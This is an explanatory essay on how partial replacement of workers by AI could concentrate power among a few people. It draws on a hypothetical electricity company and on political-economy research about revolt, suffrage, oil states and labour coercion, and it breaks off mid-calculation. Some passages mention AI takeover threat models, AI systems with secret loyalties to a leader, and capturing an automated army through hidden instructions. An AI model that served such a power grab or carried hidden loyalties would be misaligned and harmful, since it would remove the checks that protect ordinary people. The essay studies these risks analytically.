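# Partial Replacement of People by AI and the Concentration of Power

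## What partial replacement is and why it might concentrate power

Partial replacement occurs when artificial intelligence (AI) takes over the work of some groups of people while other groups stay necessary or grow more powerful. Since early 2025, several researchers and essayists have argued that replacing people with AI could concentrate power, because rulers and owners have had to rely on large numbers of people who can refuse to cooperate.

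A hypothetical electricity company has 600 staff. About 400 are clerks who handle accounts and disconnections, 140 guard the sites, and 60 are engineers who keep the grid running. The director wants to cut off a district whose residents have been protesting against the company. Clerks have to process the disconnections, and some will stall or call a newspaper. Guards have to keep the crowd out of the substation, and some may have cousins in the crowd. The company then replaces the clerks with software and the guards with cameras and patrol robots. It keeps the engineers because nothing it can buy will repair a transformer. The director's legal powers have not changed, but only 60 people, instead of 600, can now obstruct the plan by refusing to take part, and 60 people are much easier to pay well or to watch.

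The director is one of the few in command, the people who decide what the AI systems do. In other cases, they may be heads of state, senior officials or officers. The clerks and guards are displaced groups, because AI does their work and nobody needs their cooperation any more. The engineers are a still-needed group. AI cannot yet do their work, and the director cannot act without them. Under total replacement, AI would replace the engineers too and do all the work that matters to owners and rulers, who would then need no one's labour.

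Leverage is the power a group has because others lose something if it stops cooperating. Borretti's *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* gives examples: truck drivers can halt an economy by striking, and police can let a protest topple a government by standing back. A check is anything that can stop or punish the use of power, such as a clerk's refusal, a court order or a lost election. Concentration of power means that fewer people make the important decisions and fewer others can stop them. It comes in degrees. *Extreme power concentration*, a briefing from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, covers the extreme case, in which a small number of people make all the important decisions about the future. The director of the electricity company is far from that extreme but has moved some way towards it.

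### What AI agents can do in late 2026

The accounts software in the example would be an AI agent, or a team of them. An agent is a program built around an AI model. It takes a goal in plain language, plans the steps, uses tools such as a web browser or a company's databases, checks the results and continues until it has finished, with little human direction.

In late 2026 the best agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that two years earlier AI models could barely finish one line of code, but that some programmers, among them engineers at Anthropic, now let AI write nearly everything. These agents work at a computer, so the clerks in the example are easier to replace than the guards. Amodei expects physical jobs to be protected only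 for a while, because he thinks capable AI will speed up the design of robots and then control the robots.

Partial replacement has reportedly already happened in consulting. The newsletter precariatmusings, in *What happens when the elite-human-capital jobs get automated away?*, retells reports from the Australian Financial Review that PwC used 18 agents in place of much of a 40-person team and cut a project from 18 months to 90 days. The agents handled coding, testing and documentation while people moved to oversight. PwC Australia also raised average partner pay although profits were falling. This account is second-hand and is about money and headcount; nothing in it suggests that the consultants had been a check on the partners. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) reports that an MIT study of more than 20 companies found a similar shift into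 supervisory roles, and treats any wider loss of influence as possible but not yet measured.

### How it differs from AI takeover and from inequality

Much writing on AI risk concerns AI takeover, in which AI systems seize power. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes this from the case where a group of humans uses AI to seize power over everyone else. Bales uses "disenfranchisement" to mean that humans lose their influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. By that definition, humanity under a single human dictator is not disenfranchised, because a human still decides. Partial replacement can take away most people's say in these decisions without disenfranchising humanity in this sense.

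The AI systems in the electricity company do exactly what the director wants. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that AI can change power relations among people without acting independently, including when it behaves as its operators intend. Better technical methods for making AI follow instructions therefore don't solve this problem on their own, because the director wants guards that obey perfectly.

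Income inequality is also distinct from concentration of power. A country can be very unequal and still let its poorer citizens vote out a government or win in court. Amodei discusses job loss and inequality separately from a concentration of wealth so great that a small group effectively controls government policy and ordinary citizens have no economic leverage to respond.

People can also lose leverage while keeping their income. Borretti imagines an economy in which AI takes today's jobs and people move into care, hospitality, live performance and fitness instruction. Everyone has work, perhaps nicer and better paid than before. But if all the world's podcasters went on strike, nothing would happen. People in that economy would have wages but very little leverage, and unemployment statistics would not show the loss.

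Power can also concentrate without anyone losing a job. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei was uncomfortable with how much power had gathered in a few AI companies "almost overnight, almost by accident", partly through chance in who ended up leading them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists other routes. For example, someone could capture an automated army through a cyberattack or hidden instructions, or growth could be so fast that a smaller fraction of people comes to hold most wealth. These routes can combine with partial replacement, but they do not require anyone to lose leverage.

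### The argument in five premises

The case for expecting partial replacement to concentrate power runs as follows.

1. Owners and rulers face restraint partly because they need many people to cooperate.
2. AI takes over the work of some groups well before that of others.
3. Those in command have reasons to replace groups that could refuse them.
4. Displaced groups cannot stop or reverse this.
5. No one who remains restrains the few in their place.

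So power concentrates, unless people build new checks.

Most of the material for these premises comes from three works published between January and April 2025. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) relies most on the first premise. It argues that large social systems serve human wants through explicit channels, including voting and consumer choice, and through an implicit one, which is that economies and states have never been able to run without human labour and thought. A state needs workers, taxpayers, and security forces whose members can question an order, so it has to keep enough of them on its side. The paper also gives a motive for premise 3. A government that prizes stability will like AI systems because, if their owners succeed in controlling them, they do not build independent power bases, take bribes or defy authority out of conviction. For premise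 4, the paper suggests that AI-equipped security forces might predict unrest and shut it down before it put any pressure on the state.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, also starts from the observation that even dictators rely on others. Its subject is narrower, covering illegitimate seizures of state power in which AI does work that once required many human supporters. It traces the danger to AI systems openly loyal to a leader, systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the strongest AI. The paper focuses most on the motive for replacing people and on who is left to object afterwards. In one scenario, a popular president orders AI systems deployed throughout the executive branch and demands that they put presidential directives first, with only minimal legal checks. Officials resign and the media protest, but the courts let it proceed.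 After a successful coup, the new ruler could replace even the closest allies who had helped.

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) gives two reasons why powerful actors care about ordinary people. People yield a return through taxes or profits, and they affect whether the powerful can keep their position. The essays put more weight than the other two works on premise 2, the order of replacement, and describe companies automating from the most junior staff upward. They also compare a state that depends on AI revenue with one that depends on oil revenue.

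Others have since made the same argument. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's statement of how its AI model Claude should behave, gives the most compact version of the first premise. It says that people who seize power illegitimately have needed soldiers, officials and citizens to go along, and that AI could remove this "natural check" by making their cooperation unnecessary. 80,000 Hours illustrates the scale with the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon, which has about 1.5 million. Whoever runs an undertaking of that size has to persuade many people that it is good, or at least acceptable. With an AI workforce, much of that persuasion would be unnecessary.

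### Where the premises are weakest

The word "partly" in premise 1 matters because incentives are only one of three reasons Drago and Laine give for states coming to care more about people over the past few centuries. The other two are liberal and individualist ideas, and the wealth and technology that made help affordable. Labour-replacing AI directly weakens the incentives, but it should make help more affordable, and its effect on the ideas is unknown. Someone who thinks the ideas mattered most can accept the whole argument about lost leverage and still expect a fairly mild result.

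The argument does not strictly need premise 3. If the electricity company replaces its clerks only to save money, the check they provided still disappears. But if employers and governments also wanted control, they would target the groups most able to refuse, replacing them earlier than cost alone would justify and keeping them out even if the machines turned out to be expensive or bad at the job. The two motives therefore predict different orders of replacement, and the historical record of labour-saving machines can help to distinguish them.

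The sources disagree about whether displaced people can fight back. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal study of liability for AI agents, observes that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for a tax on AI use, argues that governments that draw their revenue from AI will no longer need citizens' support and will respond to them less, so the tax has to pass before that happens. Both could be right at different times. Displaced people may have a period in which their votes still have enough influence to secure more durable protections, and in that case the speed of replacement matters as much as its extent.

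Premise 5 is the broadest, because it has to rule out every remaining source of restraint: staff who are still needed, rival companies and politicians, courts, and the AI systems themselves. Anthropic, for example, wants Claude to act as one of the "many hands" that a power grab requires and to refuse to take part, even when the request comes from Anthropic. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that concentration alone does not establish catastrophe or permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts either must explain why the available means of correction would fail. That demand is fair, and premises 4 and 5 have to supply the explanation. The conclusion above is more modest than catastrophe, but it depends on the same explanation.

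### Why the partial case needs its own argument

Nearly all of this literature assumes full or almost full automation. Kulveit and colleagues describe machines that outcompete people in "almost all societal functions". Drago and Laine assume that human labour has at most trivial market value for the vast majority of tasks people now do for wages. Forethought considers AI that surpasses top human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power, and robots that can stand in for soldiers. Under these assumptions, premises 4 and 5 need almost no further argument. If the few do not need other people's work, those people have no leverage, and there are no engineers left for the few to worry about.

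Without the assumption of full replacement, the argument no longer depends on forecasting a machine that can do everything, since software that can replace clerks already exists. But its conclusion is harder to establish, because the director of the electricity company still needs 60 engineers, and each of them may now be harder to defy than before. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) explains how this can happen in the labour market: when automation removes the simpler tasks in an occupation, the less expert workers drop out and the remaining expertise becomes more valuable. Automating the hardest tasks has the opposite effect, because more people can then do the job. Higher pay would not necessarily make the engineers willing to stop the director, and it might well buy their silence.

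One also can't estimate the effects of partial replacement by scaling down the results for total replacement. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model, inspired by simulations from the economists Korinek and Suh, in which wages grow for a while as automation advances and then collapse before it is complete. Drago and Laine mention another of Korinek and Suh's scenarios, in which wages drop and later recover as the share of tasks that only people can do falls sharply and then levels off. So wages at the halfway point may be moving in the opposite direction from wages at the end, and leverage might be as erratic.

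80,000 Hours and Forethought both give reasons to think that partial automation is enough to concentrate power. 80,000 Hours notes that AI could automate a large fraction of human labour even if full automation takes a long time or never arrives. Forethought does not expect full automation overnight, but argues that someone plotting a coup would not need a fully automated army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the armed forces stayed out of it. Where force is involved, the share of work that AI does may therefore matter less than whether that work is enough for the task.

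Borretti's essay suggests something similar about work. It offers a rough formula for when a group has a say in the political order:

Power ⇔ (Violence ∨ Work) ∧ Coordination

The group must be able either to fight or to withhold work that others depend on, and it must be able to act together. Borretti then has to explain why democracies have survived the move from factories to offices, where a strike does less harm. Borretti's answer is that a minority still does the vital material work. About 80% of the French economy is services, yet workers in the rest can paralyse the country by striking, and office workers in effect free-ride on the leverage of truck drivers and dockers. If that is right, automating trucks and ports would reduce everyone's leverage, including that of people whose own jobs didn't change, and a count of lost jobs would badly understate the effect. Borretti is not fond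 of this answer because it is so hard to disprove. It would allow countries to remain liberal democracies until machines had taken over the last of the material work.

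## How being needed gives people power

Premise 1 rests on the need for people's cooperation. People can use this need in several ways, and AI threatens some of those ways much sooner than others.

### Withholding, refusing and revolting

The most common kind of leverage is the ability to withhold work or taxes. If an electricity company's clerks strike, the bills don't go out and the director loses money every day. The strike succeeds if holding out costs the director more than giving in, and if the clerks can live without wages for long enough. Taxpayers have similar leverage over a government. They rarely organise a boycott, but more often produce less, hide income or move away when the government treats them badly. A ruler who depends on their taxes has to take this into account.

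The power to disrupt by refusing orders depends more on people's positions than on how many refuse. A guard who won't clear protesters from the substation barely reduces the company's output, but the refusal may stop the disconnection. Rulers use rewards to prevent such refusals. In a New York Times op-ed on why some dictators survive, the political scientists Bueno de Mesquita and Smith observed that officers and officials do the unpleasant work of suppressing opposition only if the ruler rewards them well.

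People can revolt without having a job or an official post. An unemployed crowd can storm a palace if it is large and organised enough and the people with guns hesitate. A group replaced by software therefore loses its power to withhold work immediately, but it may keep its power to revolt for years, until the few in command no longer depend on human police. The best-known economic theory of why elites share power is about revolt, so it supports premise 1 less directly than it first appears to.

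### Why an elite might give away the vote

During the nineteenth century, most Western countries extended the vote to poorer men, even though these new voters could be expected to tax the rich. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that elites agreed because they wanted to avoid revolution and no lesser concession would have prevented it.

A simplified example shows why an elite would concede anything at all. An economy produces 100 a year, of which the majority receives 30 and the elite 70. If the majority revolts and wins, the fighting destroys 40 and the majority gets the remaining 60. If it loses, it gets nothing. When a revolt has an 80% chance of success, it is worth

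0.8 × 60 = 48

to the majority. That is more than 30, so the elite must concede. It can raise the majority's share to 48 and keep 52 for itself. Now suppose that automated policing cuts the chance of success to 30%. A revolt is then worth 0.3 × 60 = 18. The majority already has more than that, and the elite has no need to concede anything.

A revolt with a 50% chance of success is worth exactly 30 to the majority, the same as its current share. If better policing cuts the chance from 80% to 55%, the elite can offer 33 instead of 48. Below 50%, it no longer has to offer the majority any increase. If policing cuts the chance to 30%, the elite could even reduce the majority's share to just over 18 without provoking a revolt.

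The elite would give up the vote, rather than simply hand over money, because the majority can't count on the payments lasting. Suppose a revolt has an 80% chance of success only once in ten years, perhaps when a lost war and a bad harvest have filled the capital with angry crowds, and no chance in the other nine. Revolting now is worth 48 in each of the ten years, or 480 in total if we ignore interest. The elite promises to pay 48 every year, but once the crowds have gone home it will have every reason to go back to paying 30. The majority should therefore expect 48 once and 30 nine times, for a total of 318. Even if the elite handed over the whole of the first year's output, the total would be only 370, so no temporary payment can match the value of revolting. The vote can match it because it lets the majority set its own share every year, including the years when it can't threaten anyone.

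Acemoglu and Robinson set this out more generally. A fraction λ of the population, more than half, is poor. A revolution always succeeds in their model, but only a share μ of the country's capital survives it. With A for productivity and H for total capital, each poor person receives

μAH/λ

in every later period. In some periods μ is high enough to make revolution attractive, and in the rest it is zero. The probability of a dangerous period is q. They show that there is a critical value, q*. If q is above it, the elite can keep power and pay the poor whenever revolution threatens, because the poor can count on being dangerous again soon. If q is below it, only the vote prevents revolution.

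So a well-organised working class that poses a frequent threat is less likely to get the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson think this explains what happened in Germany, which had by far the largest left-wing party in Europe in the late nineteenth century. Its rulers answered with a welfare state and kept control until 1919, while Britain and France, where socialist parties and unions were much weaker, extended the vote. By the same logic, a group that expects AI to take away its leverage for good should prefer a binding guarantee now to a promise of future payments, because it could not enforce the promise later.

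### What the model leaves out

In the revolt model, the poor have power because they can seize things, not because the elite needs their work. Everyone earns an income from their own skills and property, and the elite makes no profit from the poor, so a strike would not hurt the elite. The poor could be useless to the elite and still have power, as long as they were numerous and hard to police. Automation weakens them in this model only by making revolt more destructive or, in the simplified example, less likely to succeed.

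The model also has no soldiers who might refuse to shoot, and it treats the poor as a single player. Acemoglu and Robinson justify this by assuming that the winners can deny the gains to anyone who stayed at home, and they set aside the problem that each person may stay at home because they expect everyone else to. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith object in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* (2008) that the model also leaves no room for a ruler to buy off some of the poor. This omission is serious if AI displaces some groups and enriches others, because the ruler would then have an obvious way to divide them.

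For countries that are already democracies, the most important assumption in Acemoglu and Robinson's model is that nobody can take the vote back. They acknowledge that coups happen, but argue that excluding people becomes harder once they have votes and parties. Their own account includes a counterexample: France introduced universal male suffrage after the revolution of 1848, a law of 1850 took the vote away from 2.8 million men, and Louis Napoleon's coup followed in 1851. The model explains why a threatened elite would grant the vote. The question that matters for AI is whether the vote would still bind the elite after the threat has permanently gone, and the model assumes that it would.

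### Did fear of revolution bring the vote?

In Britain, the politicians who extended the vote said they did so to prevent revolution. When the prime minister, Earl Grey, introduced the reform that became law in 1832, he told parliament, "The Principal of my reform is to prevent the necessity of revolution." The concession was small, leaving about 813,000 people able to vote and some 23 million unable to. Parliament saw no need for further reform during the calm 1850s, but it acted in 1867 after an economic downturn and riots in Hyde Park, raising the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. Sweden completed its voting reform in late 1918, when workers were protesting and revolution had broken out in Russia and Germany.

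Redistribution increased after these countries extended the vote, as Acemoglu and Robinson expected. British taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to almost 19% in 1927, and school enrolment among ten-year-olds rose from 40% in 1870 to 100% in 1900. But *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality*, a later study of more countries by Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, found that democracy has ambiguous effects on inequality. Inequality tends to rise after democratisation under some conditions, such as very unequal land ownership.

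Case histories like these have a weakness, because unrest was so common in the nineteenth century that a historian can find some before almost any reform. Aidt, Leon and colleagues, in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, therefore looked for threats from outside the country. In European data for 1820 to 1938, when a revolution broke out in one country, the odds that its neighbours would reform their suffrage were 75% higher. They found a similar result for sub-Saharan Africa between 1990 and 2007, where they used droughts to isolate riots that were not political at the outset. They estimated that these riots raised the probability of democratic change by 16.7 percentage points. This method works only if drought affects politics through riots alone, but a drought also cuts a government's revenue, which might weaken it without any riot.

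Roger Congleton, whose dissent Aidt and colleagues quote, points out that governments adopted nearly all these reforms under existing constitutional rules, that no country had a large revolt before every one of its reforms, and that many large demonstrations achieved nothing. The first point is a weak objection, since a frightened parliament can still follow its own procedures. The failed demonstrations are a stronger objection, and Aidt and colleagues accept that a shock brings reform only in a country whose economy and society are already close to the threshold for reform.

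von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, a review of how automation might affect democracy, goes further and doubts that fear of revolt was the driving force at all. Part of the evidence is that heavily armed populations are not noticeably more democratic. Gun ownership is a poor measure of the threat, though. A general strike or a mutinous regiment can bring down a government without a single privately owned rifle.

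The women's vote fits the revolt theory badly, as Acemoglu and Robinson admit. British suffragettes cut telegraph lines and bombed railway stations, but they never came close to a revolution. Acemoglu and Robinson attribute women's suffrage mostly to changed social values, and add that it threatened the rich less because it had little effect on redistribution. If they are right, half the adult population got the vote largely for reasons outside their model.

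### How many supporters a ruler needs

Another theory starts from the people who keep a leader in office. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) defines the selectorate, S, as everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition, W, is the smallest set of people whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In a directly elected presidential system, S is roughly all adults and W is half of them. In a military junta, both may be a few dozen officers.

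The size of a ruler's coalition, W, affects what the ruler buys with public money. Suppose a ruler can spend 100 either on payments to supporters or on a clean water supply worth 1 to everybody. If there are 10 supporters, each gets a payment of 10, which is worth more to them than the water. If there are 1,000, each gets only 0.1 and would much rather have the water. A ruler with a large coalition therefore provides public goods, which also benefit people outside it, while a ruler with a small coalition does better by handing out contracts and luxuries.

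The ratio of W to S also matters because it determines how loyal supporters are. A rival can promise a supporter great rewards but may drop that supporter after winning. If the new ruler needs 60 people and can choose from 60,000, a defector has a one in a thousand chance of a permanent place. If only 120 people qualify, the chance is one in two, so defecting looks much safer. A ruler is therefore most secure when relying on a few supporters whom many others could replace. This suggests that replacing the electricity company's clerks makes the director's coalition smaller but doesn't make the engineers any easier to replace.

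The comparison between a company and a state fails in one respect, because election rules set the size of the winning coalition (W) in a democracy. A president who automates the whole civil service still needs the same number of votes. Automation shrinks W only if it helps the president stay in office without winning the vote, and in that case the people whose support matters are soldiers, officials and judges.

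Bueno de Mesquita and Smith add revenue to the theory. A ruler's budget has to satisfy

R + N·r·φ(g) ≥ p·g + W·z

The left side is income. R is money that comes in regardless of what citizens do, such as oil revenue or foreign aid. The rest is tax revenue from N taxpayers, taxed at a rate r, who each produce φ(g), which rises with the supply of public goods g. The right side is spending on public goods, at a price p, and on a private reward z for each of the W supporters. The ruler can freely use whatever is left over. In these terms, Drago and Laine's warning about states that live on AI revenue is that R will grow until the tax term hardly matters.

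Dependence on taxes gives rulers a reason to allow public goods that could help people overthrow them. A free press, good communications and the right to assemble make people more productive, but they also help people organise a revolt. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith explain in *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance* that a ruler who relies on taxes loses revenue by closing the newspapers, while one who relies on oil loses hardly any. Their earlier statistical tests fit this. Under revolutionary pressure, governments with unearned revenue cut public goods and became more likely to turn authoritarian, while governments without it expanded public goods and democratised.

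This theory supports premise 1 more directly than the revolt model does, because in it citizens' productivity protects them. A ruler who needs educated, well-informed people to run the economy has to tolerate them in politics too. But threats to a ruler also come from inside the elite. Smith (2023) later tested the theory and found that which way institutions change depends on whether the masses or the elites pose the greater danger. When both are dangerous, institutions become highly volatile and the direction of change is hard to predict.

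### Taxes and mass armies

The historical sociologist Charles Tilly gave the best-known account of how rulers' needs turned into subjects' rights. In *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), Tilly argued that European rulers fought constantly and had to get money, men and supplies from people who didn't want to give them up. Rulers used force, but they also bargained, and the bargains produced parliaments, courts and recognised rights. Where there was little trade and little money to tax, as in Russia, rulers relied more on landlords and force. Tilly also noticed that many post-colonial governments didn't need to bargain with their own people because they got weapons and money from a superpower. Their armies grew strong without the government making comparable concessions.

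Tilly's evidence is comparative history, and he does not estimate how much subjects gained from being needed in a given way. There are at least good figures on the need for soldiers. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, collected army sizes for thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000 and analysed the 443 country-years in which one of them was at war. The average wartime military grew from about 95,000 in the seventeenth century to 480,000 in the nineteenth and 2.8 million in the twentieth.

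Onorato and colleagues attribute the rise of the mass army to railways. Before railways, an army had to feed itself from the land around it, and one numbering in the millions would have starved. Comparing each country with itself over time, they found that wartime militaries had about 2 million more people after 1859, the year in which railways first played a major part in a war. The share of the population under arms was 2.1 percentage points higher. They found no comparable jump after the French Revolution, to which many scholars trace the mass army. After 1970, when cruise missiles and other precision weapons allowed strikes from a distance, the share fell back to roughly its level before 1859. There have been few great-power wars since then, so the decline is less certain than the rise.

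These results show that technology can create a ruler's need for millions of people and then remove it within little more than a century, but they don't show that this need led to the right to vote. As evidence for that link, von Knebel cites research finding that European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars, and that governments found it easier to raise large armies when they extended political rights to the people who served. The economists Alesina, Reich and Riboni make a similar argument about public goods in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017). They argue that once states switched from mercenaries to conscripts, elites provided more public goods and took less for themselves so that people would be willing to fight. Elites also tried to make the population more uniform, which did not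 benefit everyone.

Mass conscription did not require democracy. According to Onorato and colleagues, Prussia introduced universal conscription in 1813, Russia in 1874 and China in 1953. Prussia did not become a full democracy for another century, and Russia and China raised enormous armies under tsars and communist parties. Needing soldiers gave these rulers a reason to make some concessions, but they could also draft people by force and appeal to nationalism.

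The end of mass armies is a better test of the argument about AI, because governments stopped needing most young men as soldiers. Britain ended conscription in 1960 and the United States in 1973. Neither country took the vote away from these men, and both still have universal suffrage. If people had the vote mainly in return for military service, someone should at least have tried to take it away. The vote may have survived because these governments still needed the same people as workers and taxpayers, or because voting rights, once universal, no longer depend on what originally secured them. The military record alone can't show which explanation is right.

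### What oil states can tell us

Oil states are the closest thing to a natural experiment in governing without taxpayers. A rentier state lives mainly on income such as oil revenue and taxes its citizens' work little or not at all. If premise 1 is right, such states should be less democratic. Early statistical work found this in data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997, even after controlling for income and each country's past regime. Ross (2013) surveyed the research in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* and found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes more durable.

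The correlation could arise in several ways. People who pay little tax may demand less say over how the government spends it. Oil money also pays for jobs and subsidies that discourage dissent, and for security services that suppress those who still protest. Only the first explanation concerns whether the ruler needs people, because a ruler who had become equally rich by taxing productive citizens could also fund jobs, subsidies and security services.

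The political scientists Haber and Menaldo rejected the finding. Oil-rich autocracies may have been autocratic before anyone found oil, or they may depend on oil because bad government ruined the rest of the economy. Comparing one country with another can't rule out either possibility. According to *The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2012), Haber and Menaldo found no evidence of a resource curse when they used data going back to 1800 and statistical models that account for each country's fixed characteristics and for worldwide changes in each year.

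Andersen and Ross reanalysed the same data and accepted that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the period before the 1970s, but found a pronounced resource curse since about 1980. They attribute the change to governments in developing countries, which in the 1970s captured oil profits that had mostly gone to foreign companies. Their choice of dates is plausible because it follows from the mechanism. Oil shouldn't free a ruler from needing taxpayers if the profits go to foreign shareholders.

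Likewise, a state whose economy runs on AI becomes a rentier state only if it can collect the AI revenue without needing its people, and if that revenue replaces what they pay. Drago and Laine give a rough idea of how far rich countries are from this. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and 6.5% in the United States. Those shares would have to rise a great deal before a state that earns AI revenue mainly by taxing companies resembled Saudi Arabia. If the companies keep the money, ordinary people may lose leverage over employers well before their government can do without them.

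Even rulers who depend entirely on oil can treat their people very differently. Drago and Laine quote Eibl and Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had slightly more than $8,000 a year per person in resource income between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell from 263 to 109 over the same period, and most people remained in abject poverty while the president's circle kept the money. Eibl and Hertog explain such differences by the threats that rulers believed they faced. A ruler who fears revolt has a reason to build clinics even if illness among his people does not reduce state revenue.

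Norway is also an oil state, but it was democratic before it found oil and remains one of the world's most secure democracies. The research by Ross and others is mostly about autocracies that last longer than they otherwise would, so it provides little evidence about democracies that stop needing taxpayers. Equatorial Guinea's experience is therefore not enough to predict how AI would affect Norway.

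### When being needed makes people less free

Being needed has often harmed people. Slave owners needed slaves and Russian landlords needed serfs, so they didn't let them leave. In *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (1970), the economist Evsey Domar argued that free land, free peasants and landowners who don't work cannot all exist together, although any two can. Where land is plentiful and workers are scarce, a free peasant can leave and farm alone, so no landlord can live off hired labour. In sixteenth- and seventeenth-century Russia, land was plentiful, the government wanted landowners who could serve as cavalry, and the peasants lost their freedom.

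Labor scarcity has had opposite results in different places. The Black Death killed a large part of Europe's population in the fourteenth century. In England, serfdom declined over the following generations as landlords competed for the remaining workers, but in much of eastern Europe it later became stricter. Domar recognized that this was a problem for a purely economic theory and concluded that the outcome depended on politics.

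Acemoglu and Wolitzky, in *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (2011), explain why a shortage of workers can lead either to better terms for them or to more coercion. In their model, an employer chooses how much to pay workers and how much to spend on guards and other means of force. When workers are scarce, what they produce sells for a higher price, so forcing more effort out of them becomes more profitable. But scarcity also raises what workers could earn elsewhere, which makes them harder to hold and coercion less worthwhile. The result depends on which effect is stronger. Scarce workers tend to gain if they can escape to a town, but may end up in forced labor if they have nowhere to go.

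This objection seriously weakens the simple version of premise 1, that rulers treat people well because they need them. People need to be able to refuse without ruining themselves, by leaving, striking together or finding another employer. Slaves had some of this ability. They worked slowly, broke tools, fled and occasionally revolted, and owners had to pay for overseers as well as food. This limited how badly an owner could profitably treat them, but still allowed terrible treatment.

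Partial replacement by AI would protect displaced groups from forced labor but could increase the danger for groups that are still needed. A regime has no reason to enslave workers whom machines can replace more cheaply, though it may neglect them, as Equatorial Guinea's did. If a government depends on 60 engineers to keep the power grid running, it has a strong reason to pay them well and an equally strong reason to confiscate their passports so that they can't leave.

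### People whom nobody needs

People can be treated well for reasons other than being needed. Democracies already support millions of people who do no paid work, including pensioners, who don't strike and are unlikely to revolt. Britain introduced state-financed pensions shortly before the First World War, and pensions are now among the largest items of public spending in rich countries.

Pensioners have something like leverage because they vote, but this reply concedes much of the objection. If people can protect themselves by voting long after they stop working, they might still be able to do so after AI has taken everyone's work. A defender of premise 1 has to argue that pensioners' votes give them power only because other people are still needed. Borretti's claim about office workers and truck drivers would then apply to retired people too, and would be just as hard to test.

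A more convincing reply is that workers have selfish as well as generous reasons to pay for pensions. They expect to be old one day, most of them have elderly parents whom they would otherwise have to support, and pensioners once paid taxes for someone else's retirement. Whether people who are still needed would feel the same about a displaced group depends on whether they expect to be displaced too. An engineer who thinks software will replace engineers next has a selfish reason to vote for generous support now, but one who feels permanently safe lacks that reason.

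Support for severely disabled people who will never hold a paid job is harder to explain by self-interest, although anyone can become disabled. Sympathy and moral conviction must explain much of it, and these have failed to protect disabled people under dictatorship. Nazi Germany murdered many thousands of them in institutions, and its propaganda presented them as a burden on everybody else. The regime needed workers and soldiers, but that did not protect people who were neither. This suggests that people without leverage depend heavily on the political system they live under, and premise 1 is partly a claim about what keeps that system in place.

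### How much of the premise survives

The evidence that being needed gives people power is strongest where people are trying to win rights from a ruler. Revolutions in neighboring countries preceded suffrage reforms, and oil money has helped autocrats survive since about 1980. The evidence is much weaker for countries where rights are already secure. British and American voters kept the vote after they stopped being potential conscripts, as did Norwegians after their state gained a second source of revenue and pensioners after they stopped working. A defensible version of premise 1 would therefore be that being needed restrains rulers when people can refuse, and that it does more to help people win rights than keep them.

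Kulveit and colleagues argue that the importance of being needed is hard to recognise because nobody has ever seen its absence. This is true of total absence, but some groups have lost part of their leverage. Governments without conscripts still needed tax revenue from ordinary wages. Norway had oil revenue but still needed people to staff its police and hospitals. Pensioners can rely on workers who expect to become pensioners themselves. In each case, people lost one source of leverage while they, or others they could rely on, kept some. These cases show that removing a single dependence is usually not enough to bring democracy down, but not how democracy would fare if work, tax revenue and armed force all stopped depending on most citizens within a few decades. Partial replacement by AI lies between these two situations, and how dangerous it is depends on which groups lose their leverage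 first and whether those who keep it have any reason to use it for the rest.

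## Who is replaced first and who gains

Premise 2 is that AI takes over the work of some groups well before that of others. The electricity company example assumes this. Economists can explain why automation is uneven, and payroll and hiring data now give some idea of whose work is taken over first.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Economists who study automation usually divide a job into tasks. An engineer finds a fault from sensor readings, orders parts, repairs the transformer and writes a report. AI might do everything except the repair. A clerk checks accounts, answers customers and issues disconnection notices, and AI might do all of it. The same software would then replace the clerk but make the engineer more productive, because an engineer who writes no reports can repair more transformers.

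More productive engineers can still lose their jobs. If each repairs twice as many transformers and the number of broken ones stays the same, the company needs half as many engineers. But it may need more engineers if cheaper repairs lead it to extend the grid. Automation can also create new tasks, such as checking the software's fault reports. Researchers often score occupations by their exposure to AI, roughly how much of the work AI could do or speed up. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026), which reviews this research, points out that these scores don't show whether a firm will adopt the technology or a worker will lose a job.

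### Why the last human step becomes valuable

A bottleneck is a step that people must still do, and the rest of the work is worth little without it. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models production as a series of tasks whose qualities multiply, so one task done very badly ruins the product however well the others are done. The name refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Workers in the model have a fixed amount of time, so when a machine takes over one task, they spend more of it on the others.

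A made-up example shows what follows from this. An engineer has to find a fault, order parts and make a repair, and the result would be worth 1,000 if all three tasks were perfect. The quality of each task equals the fraction of the engineer's time spent on it. An engineer who divides the time equally produces

1,000 × ⅓ × ⅓ × ⅓ = 37

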